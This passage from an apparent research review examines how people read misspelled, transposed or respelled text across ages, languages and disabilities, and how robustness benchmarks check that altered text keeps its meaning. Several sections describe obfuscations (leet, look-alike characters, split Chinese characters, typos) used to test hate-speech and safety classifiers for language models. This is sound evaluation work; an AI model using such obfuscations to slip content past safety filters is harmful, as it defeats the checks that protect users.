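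### Readers who correct the sentence

People also correct whole sentences. In 2013, Edward Gibson, Leon Bergen and Steven Piantadosi proposed that readers treat a sentence as a possibly damaged version of what the writer intended. Spinelli, Yang and Lupker (2024), in *Rapid Serial Visual Presentation of transposed-word sequences in the grammatical decision task*, describe this as rational inference, in which readers combine their knowledge of what people normally say with their knowledge of the errors they and others make. Readers make the same calculation for single words.

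Gibson and his colleagues tested how people interpret implausible sentences such as *The mother gave the candle the daughter* by asking a question after each one. In the literal reading, the candle receives the daughter. Many people instead answered as if the daughter had received the candle, a reading that only requires assuming the writer left out *to*. They were less willing to correct *The mother gave the daughter to the candle*, where the writer would have had to add a word by accident. They seldom corrected *The ball kicked the girl*, which needs two extra words to become *The ball was kicked by the girl*.

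People also corrected implausible sentences more often when more of the other sentences in the experiment contained errors, and took them literally more often when more of the others were implausible. Similar effects are likely when people are hired to check a benchmark. An annotator who has just read fifty misspelled sentences will probably be more generous to the next one than a user who sees it on its own, so the checks should mix altered and clean texts in realistic proportions.

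The theory also predicts that losing a *not* does harm when the remaining sentence is plausible. Readers readily infer that a single word has been dropped, but a plausible sentence gives them no reason to. Most people would probably supply the missing word in *Please do touch the wet paint*, but nobody would in *The museum is open on Mondays*, which is plausible as written.

Readers who are willing to correct apparent errors can also change a message the writer intended. News and jokes are often implausible. If readers could attribute the strangeness to a careless edit, they are more likely to misread a true report of something strange than an ordinary sentence with the same typo.

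### Words that change places

Readers can also miss a swap of two words. In 2018, Jonathan Mirault, Joshua Snell and Jonathan Grainger asked people to decide as fast as possible whether five words formed a grammatical sentence. People were slower and made more errors on *The white was cat big*, which becomes a sentence if two words are swapped, than on *The white was cat slowly*, which no single swap can fix. This transposed-word effect resembles the transposed-letter effect. In a later experiment, Snell and Grainger found a larger effect when the swapped words were neighbours inside the sentence (*the was man old*) than when they were the first and last words (*old man was the*).

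*Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading* found that readers missed a swap of two words more often when both words were short and when their eyes skipped one of them. The swap disrupted their eye movements only on trials where they went on to call the sentence ungrammatical. On the other trials, the change passed even the strictest test for those readers, since they didn't notice it and it didn't measurably slow their reading.

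Researchers disagree about the cause. Mirault and his colleagues argued in 2018 that people recognize several words at once and can lose track of their order. Others think people recognize one word at a time. *Readers Are Parallel Processors* points out that both kinds of theory can explain readers' eye movements. It adds that the older argument for one-word-at-a-time reading rested partly on simplicity, because a person who reads that way can't mix up the order of the words.

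But people miss swaps even when they must read one word at a time. Huang and Staub (2022), in *The transposed-word effect does not require parallel word processing*, showed each word for 250 milliseconds, and readers still missed some swaps. Mirault, Vandendaele and colleagues (2022), in *Transposed-word effects when reading serially*, showed each word for 300 milliseconds. People again made more errors on the swapped sequences than on the controls, although their answers were no longer slower. Spinelli and colleagues found that showing words one at a time reduced the effect by the same amount whether each word appeared in the middle of the screen or in its proper place on the line. Knowing when a word appeared seems to help readers track word order, while its position on the line adds little.

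A serial theory can explain these results if readers hold a few recognized words in memory before fitting them into the sentence, and correct their order at that stage. The debate was still open in 2026, when McGowan, Elsherif and colleagues compared the two accounts again in *Reading words of out order*. A benchmark builder doesn't need to settle it because, as Spinelli and colleagues observe, either kind of theory has to include some uncertainty about word order to explain the effect.

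More importantly here, the effect is modest. People answered incorrectly only about 5% of the time in each of the first two experiments by Mirault and colleagues, so they caught nearly all the swaps. But they were looking for errors and got feedback after every trial. As with letters, readers can catch a swap and still understand the sentence.

All these sequences have only one sensible order. But when both orders are grammatical, the reader sees no error to correct. For example, *I deliberately did not open the email* means that the writer chose not to open it, while *I did not deliberately open the email* suggests that the writer opened it by accident. Word swaps are therefore safest in a benchmark when the result is ungrammatical and only one nearby order makes sense.

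### Labels that should change

A classifier can fail in two ways when someone alters its input. Hannah Chen, Yangfeng Ji and David Evans, who studied both in 2022, call a classifier *fickle* if it changes its answer although the meaning is the same, and *obstinate* if it keeps its answer although the new meaning requires a different one. Robustness benchmarks usually test only for fickleness.

A program that sorts museum notices into open and closed is fickle if it gets *The museum is not open on Mondays* right but *The museum is nto open on Mondays* wrong. It is obstinate if it still labels the notice "closed" when the text is changed to *The museum is now open on Mondays*.

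A guarantee that a program won't change its answer after a small edit can force it to keep the same answer when the meaning changes. Suppose someone certifies that the program never changes its label when one character of a notice changes. *Not* and *now* differ by one character, so the program must give the same label to two notices that differ only in that word, and one of those labels must be wrong. Training can't fix this, because the guarantee itself treats every edit of a given size as harmless.

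Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images in 2020. They altered pictures of handwritten digits until people saw a different digit, keeping the changes small enough for certain classifiers to withstand. Those classifiers still gave the original digit. Defending classifiers against small changes made them less accurate on these pictures than undefended ones.

Chen, Ji and Evans found a similar trade-off in text. They tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two sentences are paraphrases. A model was fickle if its answer changed when a word was replaced with a synonym, and obstinate if its answer stayed the same when an antonym should have changed it. Standard training against fickleness could make the models more obstinate. The researchers reduced both errors by training the models to treat an original sentence as similar to its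 harmless variant and different from its meaning-changing variant. The trade-off therefore comes at least partly from training against only one of the errors, and developers can avoid some of it if they have examples of both kinds of variant.

Synonyms and antonyms are whole words, so those results don't settle what happens with misspellings. A more recent test by Sperduti and Moreo comes closer to settling it. They trained small versions of BERT from scratch, one on normal Wikipedia text and another on text with the inner letters of every word in alphabetical order. Swapping inner letters can't change the second model's output, because *trial*, *trail* and *tairl* all become the same string when their inner letters are sorted. For the same reason, the model can distinguish a trial from a trail only by context.

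This blindness hardly showed in the average score on GLUE, a set of standard language tests. The model trained on normal text scored 0.712. The other scored 0.675 after the same amount of training and 0.709 after four times as much. The gap was wider on the test of whether a sentence is grammatical, where the normal model scored 0.195 and the longer-trained one 0.138. Both scores are poor, and one run per model is limited evidence. (A third model, trained with all letters in alphabetical order, beat the normal one at recognizing positive and negative film reviews.) The small difference in the average is not surprising, because few items in such tests depend on telling *trial* from *trail*.

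A count of changed answers is even less informative on its own. The label flip rate that Pinneri and Louizos used for guard models would be zero for a classifier that labels every text safe. A fairer score pairs the altered texts, so that the museum program earns a point only if it keeps its answer for *nto open* and changes it for *now open*. A program that always gives the same answer then scores zero, as does one that changes its answer at every typo.

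## Differences between readers, languages and machines

The museum program should keep its answer for *nto open* because people still read *nto* as *not*. Most of the evidence for this comes from university students reading a European language. An altered text may slow other readers down more, or they may fail to understand it. The alteration fails to preserve the meaning only for readers who don't understand the text.

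### Older adults

*Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* compared 20 adults aged 18 to 27 with 20 aged 65 to 76 as they read 80 sentences. In three-quarters of the sentences, every word of five or more letters had two neighbouring letters swapped.

| Swap | Example | Younger adults, time per sentence | Older adults, time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 2,521 ms | 3,156 ms |
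| Inner letters | probelm | 2,744 ms (+9%) | 3,585 ms (+14%) |
| Last letters | problme | 3,200 ms (+27%) | 3,983 ms (+26%) |
| First letters | rpoblem | 3,431 ms (+36%) | 4,647 ms (+47%) |

The older adults also read normal text more slowly, and only swaps at the beginning of a word slowed them significantly more than they slowed the younger adults. In a second experiment, each misspelled word changed to its correct spelling once the reader's eyes had moved past it, and the age difference in the effect of swaps disappeared. The extra slowing therefore seems to happen when older readers reread a sentence and see the misspelling again.

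Participants read more slowly but still understood most of what they read. They answered 94% of the comprehension questions correctly, with no significant difference between age groups or kinds of swap. When they went through the sentences again and circled the words they did not understand, 31 of the 40 circled no swapped words, and nobody circled more than two. Each person had seen about 245 swapped words, so the group circled at most 18 out of nearly 10,000, or less than 0.2%.

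That is well below the one or two per cent estimated for the Durham students, who read similar sentences. A second reading must have helped, and a reader who mistook one word for another would have had no reason to circle it. The older participants had good corrected eyesight and normal scores on a test for cognitive impairment, so the result may not hold for everyone over 65.

### Children

In *The influence of children's reading ability on initial letter position encoding*, Pagán, Blythe and Liversedge (2021) had 24 adults and 48 children of about nine read sentences with swapped letters. *Bandage*, for example, became *abndage*, *nabdage* or *bnadage*. After some sentences, the participants chose which of two words, such as *bandage* or *baggage*, had been in the sentence. The adults were always right, and the children were right 97% of the time. Comprehension was no worse for sentences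 with swaps than for intact ones.

However, these results exclude six children who scored below 65% on either kind of question. Excluding them makes sense in a study of eye movements, but a recovery rate has to include the readers who fail. It isn't clear that the misspellings caused their low scores, since the questions also covered intact sentences. Choosing between two words is also easier than naming the word unaided.

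Swapping the first two letters of a word added 251 milliseconds to the time children spent on it before moving on, and 109 milliseconds to the time adults spent. But children needed 538 milliseconds for the correctly spelled word, compared with 249 for adults, so the relative increases were almost the same, at 47% and 44%. If a benchmark limits added reading time in milliseconds, the same swap will look more than twice as harmful for children.

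Among the children, the better readers were slowed more by swaps that moved the first letter. Pagán and colleagues favour the lexical tuning hypothesis, according to which a child who knows few words can identify one from a rough match but needs more precise spelling after learning many similar words. In the noisy-channel model, a child who knows fewer words has fewer competing words in the sum.

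### Readers with dyslexia

Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty with reading words accurately and fluently. *Parafoveal processing and transposed‐letter effects in dyslexic reading* (Kirkby, Barrington and colleagues, 2022) compared 25 university students with dyslexia and 26 without. The students with dyslexia took 48% longer to read each sentence (4,252 milliseconds against 2,872), but both groups answered about 96% of the comprehension questions correctly.

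Each misspelling in this experiment was only a preview, which changed to the correct word before the reader looked directly at it. The table gives the time readers then spent on the word before moving on.

| Preview of *nearly* | Students with dyslexia | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| *nearly* | 298 ms | 253 ms |
| *enarly* (swapped) | 337 ms | 261 ms |
| *acarly* (replaced) | 340 ms | 286 ms |

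The preview with swapped letters slowed students without dyslexia by 8 milliseconds. It slowed students with dyslexia by 39 milliseconds, almost as much as the preview with replaced letters did. For them, the usual advantage of swapped over replaced letters appeared only in a later measure that includes time spent going back to earlier words.

*Parafoveal Processing and Transposed‐Letter Effects in Developmental Dyslexic Reading* (Kirkby, Barrington and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 children with dyslexia, whose average age was ten. Previews with swapped letters helped them more than previews with replaced letters. On the measure that includes time spent going back, they took about as long after a swapped preview (741 milliseconds) as after a correct one (753). The researchers conclude that these children were less sensitive to letter order than other children, whereas the adults with dyslexia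 had seemed to depend on it more. This contrast is uncertain because the study tested so few children and discarded a third of the trials.

Dyslexia also takes several forms. *Insights from letter position dyslexia on morphological decomposition in reading* concerns people who mainly confuse the order of letters within words and might read a correctly spelled *trail* as *trial*. Neither experiment by Kirkby and colleagues left a misspelling on the screen, so they don't provide recovery rates. A benchmark meant to stay readable for people with dyslexia needs its own test with them.

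### Spelling skill and familiar respellings

Lee and colleagues found that spelling skill made little difference to the transposed-letter effect among 100 adults. The participants were students and staff at one university, with an average age of 20, so differences could be larger in the general population. Lee and colleagues also describe a study of Catalan children of about twelve, in which those who were better at reading made-up words were less likely to mistake strings like *mohter* for *mother*.

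A weak speller can read *benafit* without noticing the error, so spelling skill may affect whether people notice an alteration more than whether they recover the word. Unspaced text is an exception, as better spellers read it more accurately.

Few studies directly compare how well a community's members and outsiders read its respellings. The Spanish students who saw M4T3R14L had never come across leet, so familiarity isn't necessary when a character looks like the letter it replaces. Familiarity should matter more for *gr8*, where the reader has to know that the digit stands for a sound. In the noisy-channel definition, P(*x* | *w*) is higher for someone who has often seen *gr8* used for *great* than for a newcomer. Test builders who collect respellings from a forum should therefore have some of its regular readers check them, and some outsiders too if the test is meant to cover outsiders.

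### Hebrew and English

*Cambridge University versus Hebrew University* (Velan and Frost, 2007) tested whether swapped letters are as harmless in Hebrew as in English. The same bilingual participants read sentences in both languages. Each word appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants then had to reproduce the whole sentence with the correct spelling. Half the sentences had swapped inner consonants in three words, as in *My sitser accused me of litfing some skitrs from her closet*.

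The participants reproduced 86% of the critical English words when the words were intact and 84% when letters were swapped. In Hebrew, they reproduced 84% and 59%. About 30% of the Hebrew words that people would otherwise have reproduced were therefore missing or wrong, so slower reading can't be the whole explanation. With unlimited time, readers might have worked out more of these words.

Velan and Frost propose an explanation based on how Hebrew words are built. Most combine a root of three consonants, which carries the core meaning, with a pattern that has slots for those consonants. In Maltese, a related language written in the Latin alphabet, *miktub* (written) similarly combines the root *k-t-b* with the pattern *mi--u-*. If readers find a Hebrew word through its root, swapping two root letters can lead them to a different root or to none.

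Letter order matters so much in a short root because it distinguishes roots that share the same letters. The 22 Hebrew letters can form 9,240 sequences of three different letters, but only 1,540 sets if order is ignored. Not every sequence is a root, but a reader who ignored order would have up to six candidates for each set. Hebrew also leaves many vowels unwritten, so there are fewer other letters to help the reader identify the word.

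In 2011, Velan and Frost repeated the experiment and added Hebrew words without such a root, many of them of foreign origin. Swaps in these words reduced accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. Both kinds of word use the same script, so unwritten vowels can't be the only cause. Masked priming showed a similar difference, with effects between −11 and 8 milliseconds for words with roots and about 20 milliseconds for words without them.

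But building words from roots does not by itself make a language hard to read when letters are swapped. Perea, Gatt and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with 20 Maltese students in *Are all Semitic languages immune to letter transpositions?*, always swapping two root consonants, as in *lisbet* for *libset* (wore). The students reproduced 81.0% of the intact words and 81.5% of the swapped ones. It made no difference whether the swap produced another existing root.

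Maltese writes its vowels and now forms most new words without roots. Perea and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty in Hebrew to the combination of its writing system and word structure. The Maltese experiment was small and had only two swapped words per sentence, but an effect of 25 points would have been hard to miss.

### Arabic, Korean, Japanese and Chinese

Arabic also builds words on roots and usually leaves short vowels unwritten. In *Parafoveal processing of orthographic, morphological, and semantic information during reading Arabic*, a preview with swapped root letters slowed readers as much as an unrelated preview, and slowed them even more when the swapped letters formed another real root. As a preview, a misspelling that contains all the right letters can therefore slow readers more than one that has little in common with the word.

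Researchers cite Lee and Taft's 2009 study of Korean in opposite ways. Perea and colleagues list Korean among the languages with a transposed-letter effect, while others say Korean lacks the effect seen in European languages. A weaker effect is plausible because each letter has a distinct place in a Korean syllable block, and English readers made fewer errors when letters were stacked in the same way.

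A Japanese hiragana character usually stands for a whole syllable, so a single swap changes more of the word than it does in English. Exchanging the middle characters of *to-mo-da-chi* (friend) gives *to-da-mo-chi*. In *The effect of typoglycemia on reading comprehension and eye tracking*, Micheletto, Umikawa and colleagues (2025) had native speakers read an easy passage from a children's book and a harder one from a novel, both with swapped characters. They had more trouble with the novel. The researchers also suggest that swaps speed up reading and improve comprehension, which would contradict nearly all the other evidence. Their abstract contains no comprehension scores, and it describes readers skipping the altered words, which saves time whether or not they understood them.

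In Chinese, swapping two characters can produce a different word. *Flexible Coding of Morpheme Position Information in Tibetan Reading* gives the example of 蜜蜂 (bee) and 蜂蜜 (honey). Each character is a meaningful part of the word, so the closest English equivalent is swapping the halves of *bookcase* rather than two of its letters. Edit limits designed for English are also unsuitable for Chinese, because a limit of two edits allows a program to turn any two-character word into any other.

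### Can one model cover every language?

These differences are a problem for models of letter order, which mostly treat flexibility as a basic property of how people code letters. In the 2007 study, Velan and Frost argued that flexibility may instead depend on the words of a particular language. *Towards a universal model of reading* (Frost, 2012) extended the challenge to the whole generation of models built to explain the effects of swapped letters. In Perea and colleagues' summary of the argument, readers can be flexible about order when letter sequences are not very predictable. In Hebrew, the patterns strongly constrain where the root letters can go, so readers concentrate on those letters and need them in the right places.

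Other researchers replied that some uncertainty about letter order is common to all readers. *Transposed Letter Priming Effects and Allographic Variation in Arabic* takes this view, and suggests that one reason priming varies is that Arabic letters change shape with their position in a word. In 2012, Kinoshita, Norris and Siegelman found that swapped Hebrew letters do produce priming in the same-different task, which doesn't require readers to find the word among all the others they know. Jonathan Grainger, who helped develop the open-bigram models, accepts in *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading* that a universal model has to work across writing systems, and notes that most of his research has been in French.

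A noisy-channel model makes the two positions easier to reconcile, because early vision can be equally uncertain about letter order in all readers while the competing words differ between languages. This uncertainty does little harm to reading if only one known word fits the letters, but a lot if several do. A benchmark builder who translates an English test into Hebrew or Arabic therefore can't assume that swapping inner letters preserves meaning.

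Even readers of the same language can differ, depending on whether they read by sight or touch. In an experiment in *Raeding with the fingres*, swapped letters slowed braille readers substantially more than sighted ones.

### What a language model receives

A language model normally receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. *Relationship* may be a single token. A misspelling such as *relatinioshp* is unlikely to be in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser might divide it into *rel*, *atin*, *ios* and *hp*. The model then receives four other numbers instead of the one for *relationship*.

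The two strings look alike to a person, but their token numbers don't reflect this resemblance, so the model has to learn from its training text that the four pieces can stand for the same word. Similarly, a person sees no difference between a Latin *a* and a Cyrillic *а*, but the tokeniser treats them as different characters and may divide the word differently.

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, tested how well the language models of the time coped with this. They took 418 sentences from recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorized, and scrambled the inner letters of each word, all letters except the first, or all letters. They then asked the models to restore the original and measured the result as

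*R* = (*D*₁ − *D*₂) / *D*₁

Here *D*₁ is the total edit distance between the original and scrambled sentences, and *D*₂ is the total between the original and restored ones. The paper reverses the terms in the numerator, which would make good scores negative. Cao and colleagues call *R* a recovery rate, but it measures how much of the scrambling a model undoes, not the share of words it gets right.

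OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above 95% on all three kinds of scrambling. It could turn *gnclcinhi ish ifsrt nereg ecatkj* back into *clinching his first green jacket*. The other models did progressively worse as fewer letters stayed in place. Cao and colleagues did not test people on these sentences, but most readers would presumably read them slowly, if they could read them at all.

Restoring a text is an unusual task, so Cao and colleagues also asked the models questions about scrambled passages. They scaled each model's accuracy so that 0% was its accuracy when random letters replaced the words and 100% was its accuracy with the original text. With every word fully scrambled, GPT-4 scored 87.8% on this scale. On mathematical word problems with scrambled words and intact digits, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while the accuracy of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

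Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these scores probably understate what the best current models can do. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still shows that results for one model don't carry over to another, even from the same company.

### Word form and context inside a model

Wei and colleagues examined the internal workings of three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They scrambled anywhere from none to all of a word's inner letters, and separately replaced anywhere from none to all of the other words with underscores.

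A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers. Wei and colleagues compared the representation of the original word with that of the last token of the scrambled one:

*C* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

In this formula, *u* and *v* are the two representations, and *C* is 1 when they point in the same direction. In the final layer, *C* was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled and about 0.5 when all were. Removing the context hardly changed *C*. Wei and colleagues conclude that these models rely mainly on the form of the word, even when it is badly scrambled, whereas people turn to context when the form is not enough.

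The choice of words probably explains part of this. Every test word had at least ten letters and was a single token when correctly spelled. Very few other words share the twelve letters of *relationship*, so context was hardly needed to identify it. Context would matter more for *trail* and *trial*, which share the same letters. Llama models also process text from left to right, so the words after a misspelling can't affect how they represent it. In *The judge adjourned the trail until Monday*, the words *until Monday* could not affect how the model represents *trail*.

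The score also measures similarity between representations, not whether a model can name or use the word. The researchers found that lower scores tended to go with larger changes in the text the model would produce next, but a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the meaning survived. They tested only English and one family of models. They had no human participants, so their comparison with people rests on earlier literature, including the misreading of Larson.

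### Readable to one and not the other

A model may therefore be able to read text that people can hardly read, as GPT-4 did with the scrambled news sentences. The reverse is also possible. English readers can see that *trial* and *trail* are different words, but the model that Sperduti and Moreo trained on words with their inner letters in alphabetical order received the same string for both. Even when a person and a model can both recover a word, different alterations may be difficult for each.

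Human data can establish that a benchmark item is fair, meaning that its readers still take it to say the same thing, but not which items a model will find hard or which texts it will understand that people can't read. How the model reads a text matters when a classifier checks messages on their way to a language model, because the model also reads them.

Answering it requires testing the particular model on the altered text. The two tasks that Cao and colleagues used can also help locate a failure. If a model restores the sentence correctly but answers a question about it wrongly, it has recovered the words but failed to use them, and training it on more misspellings may not fix the problem.

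## How robustness benchmarks check that meaning survives

Asking readers whether an altered text still means the same thing is slow and expensive, so most benchmark builders instead limit the number of edits, cite research on jumbled letters, compute a similarity score, or have a few people rate a sample.

### A cap on edits

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that could change at most 10% of the characters in a news story. Recent tests of safety classifiers use similar rates. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) describes a test that deletes, replaces or inserts 5%, 10% or 15% of the characters in tweets. *HoloAegis* (2026), a paper on filters for language models, uses leet spellings at a rate of 25%.

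A replacement rate for the whole text doesn't limit the damage to a single word. If a program picks the letters to replace at random, about 4% of seven-letter words end up with two or more wrong letters at a rate of 5%, and 28% do at a rate of 15%. The Finnish readers tested by You and colleagues lost about half of their advantage over guessing when a word had two wrong letters.

The RoBERTa-OTA paper reports its classifier's largest lead over a simpler one (an F1 score of 85.8% against 81.2%) when 15% of characters were insertions. Readers are also more likely to fail to recognize words at that rate than at 5% or 10%, so part of the lead may come from tweets that people could not read.

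The same rate can also be harsh or mild, depending on the kind of change. *HoloAegis* calls its leet test aggressive, and the filter's score fell from 0.958 to 0.881. Yet M4T3R14L, with half its letters replaced, primed MATERIAL nearly as well as the word itself did. People may well find 25% leet easier to read than 15% wrong letters.

Some benchmark builders instead copy the mistakes that people make, but these can also change the meaning. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tests classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, using typing errors that average 3.33 character edits per text. One of its edits replaces a final question mark with a full stop, a common slip that would turn the question *The museum is open?* into a statement. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark, has a noisy version of its 900 test items, with errors that include changed accents and other marks on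 letters. Such a change can turn *sąd* (court) into *sad* (orchard).

Ebrahimi and colleagues added a rule that would exclude many such cases by rejecting any change that produced a word in the vocabulary, but it misses real words that the vocabulary lacks. One of their examples turns *ships* into *hips*, so either the vocabulary lacked *hips* or they did not apply the rule there.

### What *HotFlip* took from Rawlinson

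Ebrahimi and colleagues cite Rawlinson's 1976 thesis to support the claim that readers can probably still get the meaning after a few character changes. But Rawlinson mainly studied words whose middle letters had changed places, and the *HotFlip* program never swaps letters. About 80% of its changes replace a letter, and the rest are deletions and insertions, with twice as many deletions as insertions. It can also change the ends of words, as in the paper's example *mooP* for *mood*.

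The difference matters because replacing letters disrupted reading far more than swapping them in the experiments on running text. One *mooP* in a story would probably give a reader little trouble, but evidence about jumbled letters can't show that.

The paper's own experiment is better evidence. At least three online workers labelled each of 600 news stories, half of them altered, as world news, sport, business, or science and technology. Their median accuracy was 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the altered ones, so the topic labels fit the altered stories almost as well.

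The experiment provides less evidence about whether readers can make out the altered words. One altered story reports that South Africa's Soweto township is celebrating its hundredth birthday "in a mooP of optimism". A reader who can't make out *mood* will still classify the story as world news. The same story would need a new check if it were used to test a classifier that detects optimism.

### Similarity scores

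A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Benchmark builders compare the lists for the original and altered sentences, usually with the cosine measure that Wei and colleagues used for words inside a model, and keep the altered sentence if the score exceeds a threshold.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, compared such scores with human judgement. They examined two programs designed to cause classifier errors by replacing words with synonyms. Both required a minimum similarity between the old and new words, 0.5 in one and 0.75 in the other. One program still changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

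Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that two programs' changes to texts preserved the meaning. The programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the proposed minimum of 4. The researchers then looked for similarity thresholds that matched human judgement, and arrived at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. With these thresholds and a grammar checker, one of the programs produced texts that averaged between 3.94 and 4.18.

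| Reviews | Classifier misled, original thresholds | Classifier misled, stricter thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Films (long reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Businesses | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Films (single sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the weakness that the original program had found disappeared. Some of the drop probably occurred because the stricter thresholds also rejected good altered sentences, so the second column may overstate the classifier's robustness, while the first clearly understates it. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) similarly found that four common methods produced many replacements that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning.

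Similarity thresholds for synonyms don't carry over to misspellings. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that sentence encoders are trained mostly on correctly spelled text, so an altered word is unlike most of their training data. A low similarity score may therefore mean only that the encoder doesn't recognize the word.

Similarity scores can be a poor guide to what people can read, as a Chinese example shows. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests safety classifiers on text whose characters a program has split into their parts or rebuilt from look-alike symbols. The paper scores three altered versions of one sentence against the original, with 0.67 for split characters, 0.58 for look-alike symbols and 0.54 for an extreme form of splitting. It describes extreme splitting as hard for readers, while its annotators recovered every character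 they saw in look-alike form. A threshold that accepted the look-alike version but rejected the extreme splitting would have to fall between 0.54 and 0.58, and a threshold of 0.98 would reject all three versions.

Some benchmark builders now ask a language model to judge the altered text. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared one such judge with people. When the model decided that a text's original message was still recognizable, people agreed 83.8% of the time, so they rejected about one in six of the texts it accepted. The model more often made the opposite error, rejecting texts that people accepted.

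### Asking people to rate the meaning

The wording of the question affects what human ratings measure. Morris and colleagues note that many studies ask how similar two texts are. By that standard, *The museum is not open on Mondays* and *The museum is now open on Mondays* deserve a high score, because only one word differs. They recommend asking instead whether the changes preserve the meaning.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger survey, in which 378 people judged reviews altered by nine word-replacement methods. One question, nearly the same as the earlier one, was whether the altered text preserved the meaning of the original. The possible answers were "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) and "yes" (4). The average was 2.11, and even the best method averaged only 2.67.

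Participants also labelled reviews as positive or negative without seeing the other version. Their labels matched the official ones for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. The paper concludes that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class, but participants also disagreed with the official label for 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

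The ratings and the labels measure different things, because a review can lose much of its detail and still be plainly positive. Two of the methods each averaged 2.09 for meaning, yet people gave the right label to 87% of the texts from one and 75% of those from the other.

The number of replaced words had no measurable effect on whether people chose the right label, though texts with more replacements seemed less clear. This is further evidence against relying on a cap on replacements, because one bad replacement can reverse a review's sentiment, while several good ones don't change it.

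All the altered reviews had misled a classifier, so a larger share of them were probably faulty than in a random sample of alterations. Dyrmishi and colleagues also left out character changes, on the grounds that people notice them easily and a spellchecker can often undo them. Their score of 2.11 therefore shows how poor the output of well-known methods can be, but it doesn't predict how people would rate a sentence with a misspelling like *succses*.

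Recent safety benchmarks also use ratings, often from few people or on few texts. For *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025), four annotators rated altered sentences from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (fully readable), and the researchers discarded sentences rated below 3. The average was 3.94. Like the ratings in the LEGIT collection, these measure whether people think they can read a text, so a reader who assumes *trail* is the intended word would give it a 5.

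*HateBench* (2025) used a stricter check: annotators judged whether an altered text still targeted the same group and still deserved its label. Excluding paraphrases, between 71.4% and 100% of the texts kept their label, depending on the method. The researchers drew 30 samples, but no whole number out of 30 gives 71.4%, so at least that figure must come from fewer texts, such as 20 out of 28 or 5 out of 7.

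### HateCheck's spelling tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) checked the labels as part of building *HateCheck*, a benchmark of 29 tests for classifiers that detect hate speech. Each test targets one ability. Five concern spelling, and they contain 760 of the 3,728 items.

| Spelling change | Items |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 133 |
| Letters missing | 140 |
| Spaces between words missing | 141 |
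| Spaces added inside words | 173 |
| Leet spellings | 173 |

Five trained annotators read every item in the form a classifier would receive and labelled it as hateful or not. Röttger and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. When an item failed, they also removed every other item built from the same sentence template. Only 22 of the original 3,901 items failed. The annotators' agreement was 0.93 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

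This check is much better than a cap or a similarity score because it tests the altered text itself, but it doesn't show that the annotators identified the original word. About two-thirds of the items were hateful, so an annotator who couldn't read a word had good reason to guess that the sentence was hateful. Asking annotators to type out the sentence would have shown whether they had read the word or guessed the label.

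HateCheck also includes edits that should change the label. Each harmless item contrasts with a hateful one and differs from it as little as possible. A classifier that reacts to single words fails many of these contrasts. But the five spelling tests have no harmless contrasts. All 760 of their items are hateful, so a classifier that flagged every misspelled text would score perfectly. Adding the same misspellings to harmless sentences would fix this.

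The original scores are now out of date. In December 2020, Perspective API classified 68% to 89% of the items correctly, depending on the spelling change.

The tests also needed redesigning for other scripts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the method to more languages, has separate spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, with two fewer for Mandarin. This fits the evidence from Hebrew and Chinese, where the same operation can do much more damage than in English.

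### How many words people recovered in Ad-Word

Unlike any of these checks, *Close or Cloze?* by Moffett and Dhingra (2025) provides a recovery rate for altered words. It introduces Ad-Word, a collection of 7,911 English words that programs altered in nine ways, producing 325,724 different strings. Three of the nine ways are meant to preserve a word's sound, three imitate typing errors, and three use characters that look like the original letters.

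Five people at the researchers' university, all proficient in English, each received a spreadsheet of 500 strings and typed the word they thought each string stood for. They saw the strings without surrounding sentences, had no time limit, and could study 160 solved examples beforehand. Each of the nine kinds of alteration accounted for 53 strings, and the other 23 were unaltered words. Each rate below therefore comes from 265 answers.

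| Class | Alteration | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Respellings from the internet that sound like the word | 86.3% |
| Sound | Letter groups that can stand for the same sound | 74.3% |
| Sound | Respellings by a neural network that works from the sounds | 50.0% |
| Typing | Shuffled inner letters, missing letters or added punctuation | 68.9% |
| Typing | Common misspellings or neighbouring keys | 53.3% |
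| Typing | Respellings from the internet with similar letters but a different sound | 48.6% |
| Looks | Characters that Unicode describes as the same letter, such as accented ones | 83.0% |
| Looks | Replacements from LEGIT | 60.4% |
| Looks | Characters with a similar image | 47.2% |

Overall, the annotators recovered 64.1% of the altered words. By class, the paper gives 72.3% for sound, 56.9% for typing errors and 63.2% for looks. (The three rates for sound average only 70.2%, and an appendix gives 70.3%, so the 72.3% may be a slip.)

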